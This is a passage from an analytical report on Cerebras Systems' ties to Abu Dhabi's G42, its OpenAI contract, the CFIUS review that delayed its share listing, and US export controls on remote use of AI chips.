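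The warrant shares are non-voting Class N shares, in keeping with an earlier decision that G42's holding should carry no votes. They made up about 1.6% of all Cerebras shares in June 2026. If G42 also kept its 2021 shares, it would hold a little over 2% in total.

G42 held less than 5% of Cerebras's Class A shares in 2024, and the purchase that would have made it a major owner seems to have fallen through. Some web accounts say G42 had a 16% stake that it later sold, which is very unlikely to be true. The mistake may come from counting the purchase as complete, since its 22 million shares would equal about 16% of the 136 million that Cerebras had at the end of 2024.

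G42 also does not appear to have sold its warrant shares soon after the listing. The quarterly report lists 3,682,000 Class N shares on June 17, 2026, which equals the shares from G42's two warrants plus 168,509 that Cerebras sold to the landlord of a Canadian data centre. Class N shares normally turn into Class A shares when the owner sells them, so a sale by G42 would have reduced the Class N total.

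Abu Dhabi money in Cerebras extends beyond G42's stake. Another investor, Alpha Wave, is linked to the emirate through a partnership with the Abu Dhabi investment company Chimera. Alpha Wave's shares are separate from G42's, and this link alone does not give G42 any control over them.

### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI has replaced Abu Dhabi as the main source of Cerebras's expected revenue. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity for running AI models, under a contract that Cerebras values at more than $20 billion. Cerebras is to deliver the capacity in stages from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI will pay for each stage for three or four years, with the right to extend to five. OpenAI may order a further 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030.

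In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI contributed only $16.9 million, or 9% of Cerebras's revenue, compared with 74% from G42 and MBZUAI. At the end of March, Cerebras had contracts for $25.0 billion of work that it had not yet completed. If that includes the whole OpenAI contract, OpenAI accounts for at least four fifths of it. Cerebras expected to earn about 16% of the $25.0 billion within two years. That is $4 billion, eight times its revenue for 2025.

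The quarterly results since then are consistent with a shift away from Abu Dhabi, but they do not measure it directly. Cerebras (2026) reported $126.0 million of revenue from cloud and other services in the second quarter, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. In the third quarter this revenue reached $141.9 million while hardware sales fell to $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Services made up 67% of revenue, up from 29% in the same quarter of 2025. MBZUAI had been the main reason for the growth in hardware sales in 2025, so the fall in those sales suggests that it was buying less. But G42 and MBZUAI also pay for services, so their combined share of revenue could still be well above the 33% that came from hardware.

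Cerebras's contract with OpenAI resembles its relationship with G42. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1.0 billion to build capacity, much as G42 had paid in advance for machines. OpenAI also received a warrant for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares at almost no cost, nearly ten times as many as G42 got from its two warrants. OpenAI earns some of those shares by taking more capacity and gets all of them only if it buys the full 2,000 megawatts.

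The risks are partly different, because the OpenAI contract gives Cerebras firm commitments for years ahead but also imposes strict duties. OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract if Cerebras misses delivery deadlines or its service fails too often. If the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the rest of the loan at once. The contract also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors, which makes it harder to find other large customers.

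Cerebras has still found customers besides G42, MBZUAI and OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business agreed in March 2026 to install Cerebras computers in its own data centres, and a deal with Microsoft could bring in revenue from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, before Amazon or Microsoft could have added much revenue, customers outside those three spent about $33 million, compared with $12 million a year earlier.

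## The US national-security review and the delayed share listing

Different US rules apply to G42's two roles, as an investor in Cerebras and as a customer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign company's purchase of shares in an American business, while export rules apply to computers that leave the country. The share purchase caused Cerebras more trouble, because CFIUS had not finished reviewing it when Cerebras applied to list its shares in September 2024.

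### What CFIUS can review

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, a committee of several government departments. The committee can impose conditions on an investment or ask the president to block it. It keeps its cases confidential, so the public usually has to rely on what the companies disclose.

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business, according to Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rules. It can also review a smaller investment in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains at least one of these:

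- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in the company's major decisions, other than by voting its shares

Cerebras almost certainly counts as a critical-technology business, because the definition draws on the government's export-control lists and Cerebras needs licences to sell its computers in some countries.

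The Treasury's regulations define control as the power to decide important matters for a company, whether through votes, board seats, contracts or other means, and set no fixed threshold for it. G42 had agreed to buy 22.9 million Cerebras shares, about 14% of the total at the end of 2024 if the new shares are included. A voting stake of that size would not normally amount to control, but it might in combination with other rights.

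Making G42's shares non-voting weakens the case that it would control Cerebras. The change makes less difference under the rule on smaller investments, which already disregards influence that comes from voting. A non-voting stake would fall outside that rule only if G42 also had no board or observer seat, no private technical information and no other part in decisions. Cerebras's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 3* (2024), an August version of its S-1, identifies no director as a representative of G42. It is less clear what technical information G42 received as Cerebras's partner.

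Non-voting shares also do not reduce a company's commercial dependence on a customer. A customer that supplies more than four fifths of a company's revenue can influence its plans by threatening to delay an order, even if it owns no shares. CFIUS reviews investments, so it has no power over an ordinary purchase of computers.

G42's purchases of Cerebras computers were linked to its investment in the company. Under the August draft, if G42 or its commercial partners ordered more than $500 million of computers at once, G42 would gain an option to buy more shares at a 17.5% discount. The value of those shares would be 10% of the qualifying orders, up to a limit of almost $500 million.

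### G42's ties to China

American concern about G42 centred on China. G42 had close ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025), a Reuters report. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, also reported that CFIUS was weighing those ties. The concern was that an investor with access to an American company's chip designs or engineers might pass what it learned to a Chinese partner, deliberately or through poor security.

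Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, was the best-known critic in Congress. In January 2024 he asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, which he alleged had links to companies that support China's military.

G42 had already begun to distance itself from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In February 2024 the company said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Gallagher welcomed the sale in a statement quoted by NBC Miami.

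Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. CP24 reports that G42 had to cut off Huawei and sign a national-security agreement with the United States to get the investment cleared. Microsoft described the arrangement as a binding agreement between the two companies that gave assurances to both governments.

G42's Huawei ties and Chinese investments are well documented, and G42 in effect acknowledged them by promising to end them. The military links are an allegation in a congressional letter. The fear was that Cerebras's technology might later reach China through G42, and press reports on the review do not describe any such transfer. Selling the investments was a real concession, but it could not prove that every informal contact had ended.

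It is also hard to tell how much these concerns influenced CFIUS. Much of the press coverage relies on unnamed people. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) is another copy of the Reuters report, so it is not a second source.

### The switch to non-voting shares

Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of the planned purchase sometime between May and September 2024. They then changed the terms and asked to withdraw the notice.

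| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | G42 agrees to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares |
| June 17, 2024 | Cerebras submits a confidential draft S-1 |
| September 2024 | The companies ask CFIUS for permission to withdraw their notice |
| September 30, 2024 | Cerebras files its S-1 publicly |
| March 31, 2025 | Cerebras announces that it has resolved all open issues with CFIUS |
| April 15, 2025 | Deadline for G42's purchase |
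| October 3, 2025 | Cerebras withdraws the S-1, days after raising $1.1 billion privately |
| December 22, 2025 | Cerebras files confidentially for a second attempt |
| April 17, 2026 | Cerebras files its new S-1 publicly |
| May 14, 2026 | Cerebras shares begin trading |

In the August 2024 draft, Cerebras planned to sell G42 voting shares if CFIUS approved. If approval had not come by February 28, 2025, G42 would receive non-voting shares instead, which it could exchange for voting shares if approval came later. A month after the draft, non-voting shares had become the main plan. The *Prospectus Summary* in Cerebras' public S-1 reserves 22,851,296 non-voting Class N shares for G42.

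The wording about CFIUS also changed. The August draft makes the purchase "subject to approval" by the committee. In the *Risk Factors* section of the public S-1, Cerebras discusses only what would happen "if" CFIUS "indicates that any of these purchases" fall under its jurisdiction. By then the companies were arguing that the committee had no power over the deal, probably hoping to keep the review from delaying the listing.

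Cerebras also promised that if the government blocked the non-voting shares, it would try to agree with G42 on a "suitable economic solution" that gave G42 the same financial result as owning them. The companies had not discussed what form this might take. The promise suggests that G42 cared more about the shares' value than about voting rights.

The Class N shares could still gain votes, but normally only when G42 sold them to someone else. By 2026, Cerebras had created Class B shares with 20 votes each. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that Class B holders would have about 99.2% of the votes after the listing, so G42 would have had almost no influence through voting even if it had converted its shares.

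### The delay and the end of the review

The companies could not end the review on their own, because withdrawing a notice requires CFIUS's consent. CFIUS was still considering the withdrawal request in October 2024, according to *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*, another Reuters report, published by XM. It had not decided by late March 2025. This was a long case, since CFIUS normally has 45 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation.

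Part of the delay may have come from the change of government. Cerebras executives were waiting for the White House to fill key posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025). That cannot explain the first four months, since the Trump administration took office only in January 2025. In February it announced a policy of faster reviews for some foreign investors and tighter limits on Chinese ones. Reuters judged this bad news for G42 on March 25. Six days later, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

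Press reports disagree about what CFIUS actually decided. A Cerebras spokesperson told AGBI that the company had cleared the review, according to a summary in AGBI's *Cerebras News*. EnterpriseAM instead explained that the switch to non-voting shares had made a review unnecessary. Cerebras's announcement is compatible with at least three outcomes:

- CFIUS approved the purchase.
- CFIUS decided that it had no jurisdiction.
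- CFIUS allowed the companies to withdraw their notice.

Cerebras wrote the 2024 S-1 six months before the review ended, so the filing cannot show which of the three outcomes occurred. It shows that the companies had asked for permission to withdraw, not for approval, which makes the second or third outcome more likely than press references to "clearance" suggest. In all three cases, the government chose not to block the deal.

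The review ended two weeks before the deadline, but G42 still seems to have let the purchase lapse. The August draft shows that investors other than G42 bought the 2.7 million shares that Cerebras had by then sold in the same round. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* also links the share contract that ended in 2025 to G42.

It is puzzling that G42 passed up the chance to buy shares at about half their estimated value. Dropping the purchase may have been part of the settlement with CFIUS, but there is no direct evidence. Alternatively, G42 may have lost interest or exchanged its right to the shares for something else. The warrants it received later could be partial compensation, although Cerebras treats them as a customer discount.

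Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (December 2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor. Cerebras issued a warrant to G42 the same month, so any absence as an investor was short.

### Why Cerebras withdrew its first listing

The review, often blamed for the failure of the first listing, explains the delay much better than the withdrawal. It delayed the listing from October 2024 to March 2025. Cerebras withdrew its S-1 six months later, on October 3, 2025.

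Cerebras gave no specific reason in its withdrawal request, the trade publication Verdict noted. It wrote only that it did not intend to conduct the offering "at this time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, Feldman, the chief executive, later explained that Cerebras still planned to list but needed to update its accounts and its description of its strategy. In particular, its business of running AI models for customers over the cloud had changed.

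Feldman's explanation is plausible. Cerebras had not updated its prospectus since September 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). Its accounts ended in June 2024, before MBZUAI became a large customer. But old accounts do not fully explain the withdrawal, because a company can amend an S-1.

The private funding probably mattered more than Cerebras acknowledged. Days before the withdrawal, Cerebras raised $1.1 billion from private investors, more than the $800 million that Renaissance Capital had expected the listing to raise. Feldman said the funding would not affect the company's plans to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). That was true of the long-term plan, but the money allowed Cerebras to wait. Starting again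 also let it prepare a new prospectus confidentially.

The review may have contributed indirectly. Without it, Cerebras might have listed in late 2024, before its accounts went out of date and before it needed another private funding round. But the review does not explain why Cerebras failed to list in the six months after March 2025.

The second attempt raised $6.38 billion, about eight times what Renaissance Capital had estimated for the first. Three days before trading began, Cerebras expected to sell 30 million shares at $150 to $160 each. It sold them at $185, and the banks running the sale took up their option on another 4.5 million, according to *Cerebras Systems $6.4 billion IPO* by Davis Polk, the banks' lawyers. At $185 a share, Cerebras was worth roughly $40 billion, compared with $8.1 billion in the private round, so the delay does not seem to have hurt the price.

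### Export licences and remote use

Cerebras needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send its computers to many countries. In October 2023 the bureau updated its rules for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras disclosed in *Risk Factors* that it had obtained a licence to export CS-2s to G42 in the Emirates. But it needed no licence for the computers that G42 had bought or ordered by September 2024, which were all in the United States or would be installed there.

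The licence is therefore not evidence that any Condor Galaxy machine went to Abu Dhabi. Cerebras describes the licence as covering one model of computer and one destination, so it would not apply to the 64 CS-3s planned for India.

Keeping a machine in California makes the chips hard to divert or resell, but a customer abroad can still use them. An engineer in Abu Dhabi could send training text to CG-1, train a model there and download the finished weights without any hardware crossing a border. US export rules have generally treated such remote access as a service rather than an export of the computer.

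Since Cerebras operated CG-1, it could monitor the machine and cut off a user. The safeguards it disclosed for its own cloud services were more limited, and were meant to prevent unauthorized dealings with countries under US embargoes or sanctions, which do not include the UAE. G42 also owned the Condor Galaxy cloud service, according to the 2024 S-1, and could sell computing time to others. A Chinese company renting time through an intermediary would be harder to detect than one that signed up under its own name. Neither G42 nor Cerebras appears to have published a full list of users, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls worked.

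The US government has tried several times to close this gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Cerebras warned investors that compliance could be expensive and might limit its customers. The proposal would have required reports but not licences, so G42 could have continued training models.

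In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broader rule that extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to most of the world and added controls on the weights of very large models. The weight controls would not have affected Jais 2. They applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the estimate for Jais 2, and exempted models with published weights.

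The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. At the same time, the Commerce Department warned that providing computing power to train a model for a Chinese company could require a licence if the provider knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covers some of the most dangerous uses, but not ordinary commercial training by G42.

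US policy towards G42 became more favourable. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The government was now willing to let an Abu Dhabi company buy powerful hardware under supervision, so the American location of the first Condor Galaxy machines is less important as a safeguard.

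Remote use of restricted chips remained a concern in Congress. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department control remote access to these chips as it controls their export.
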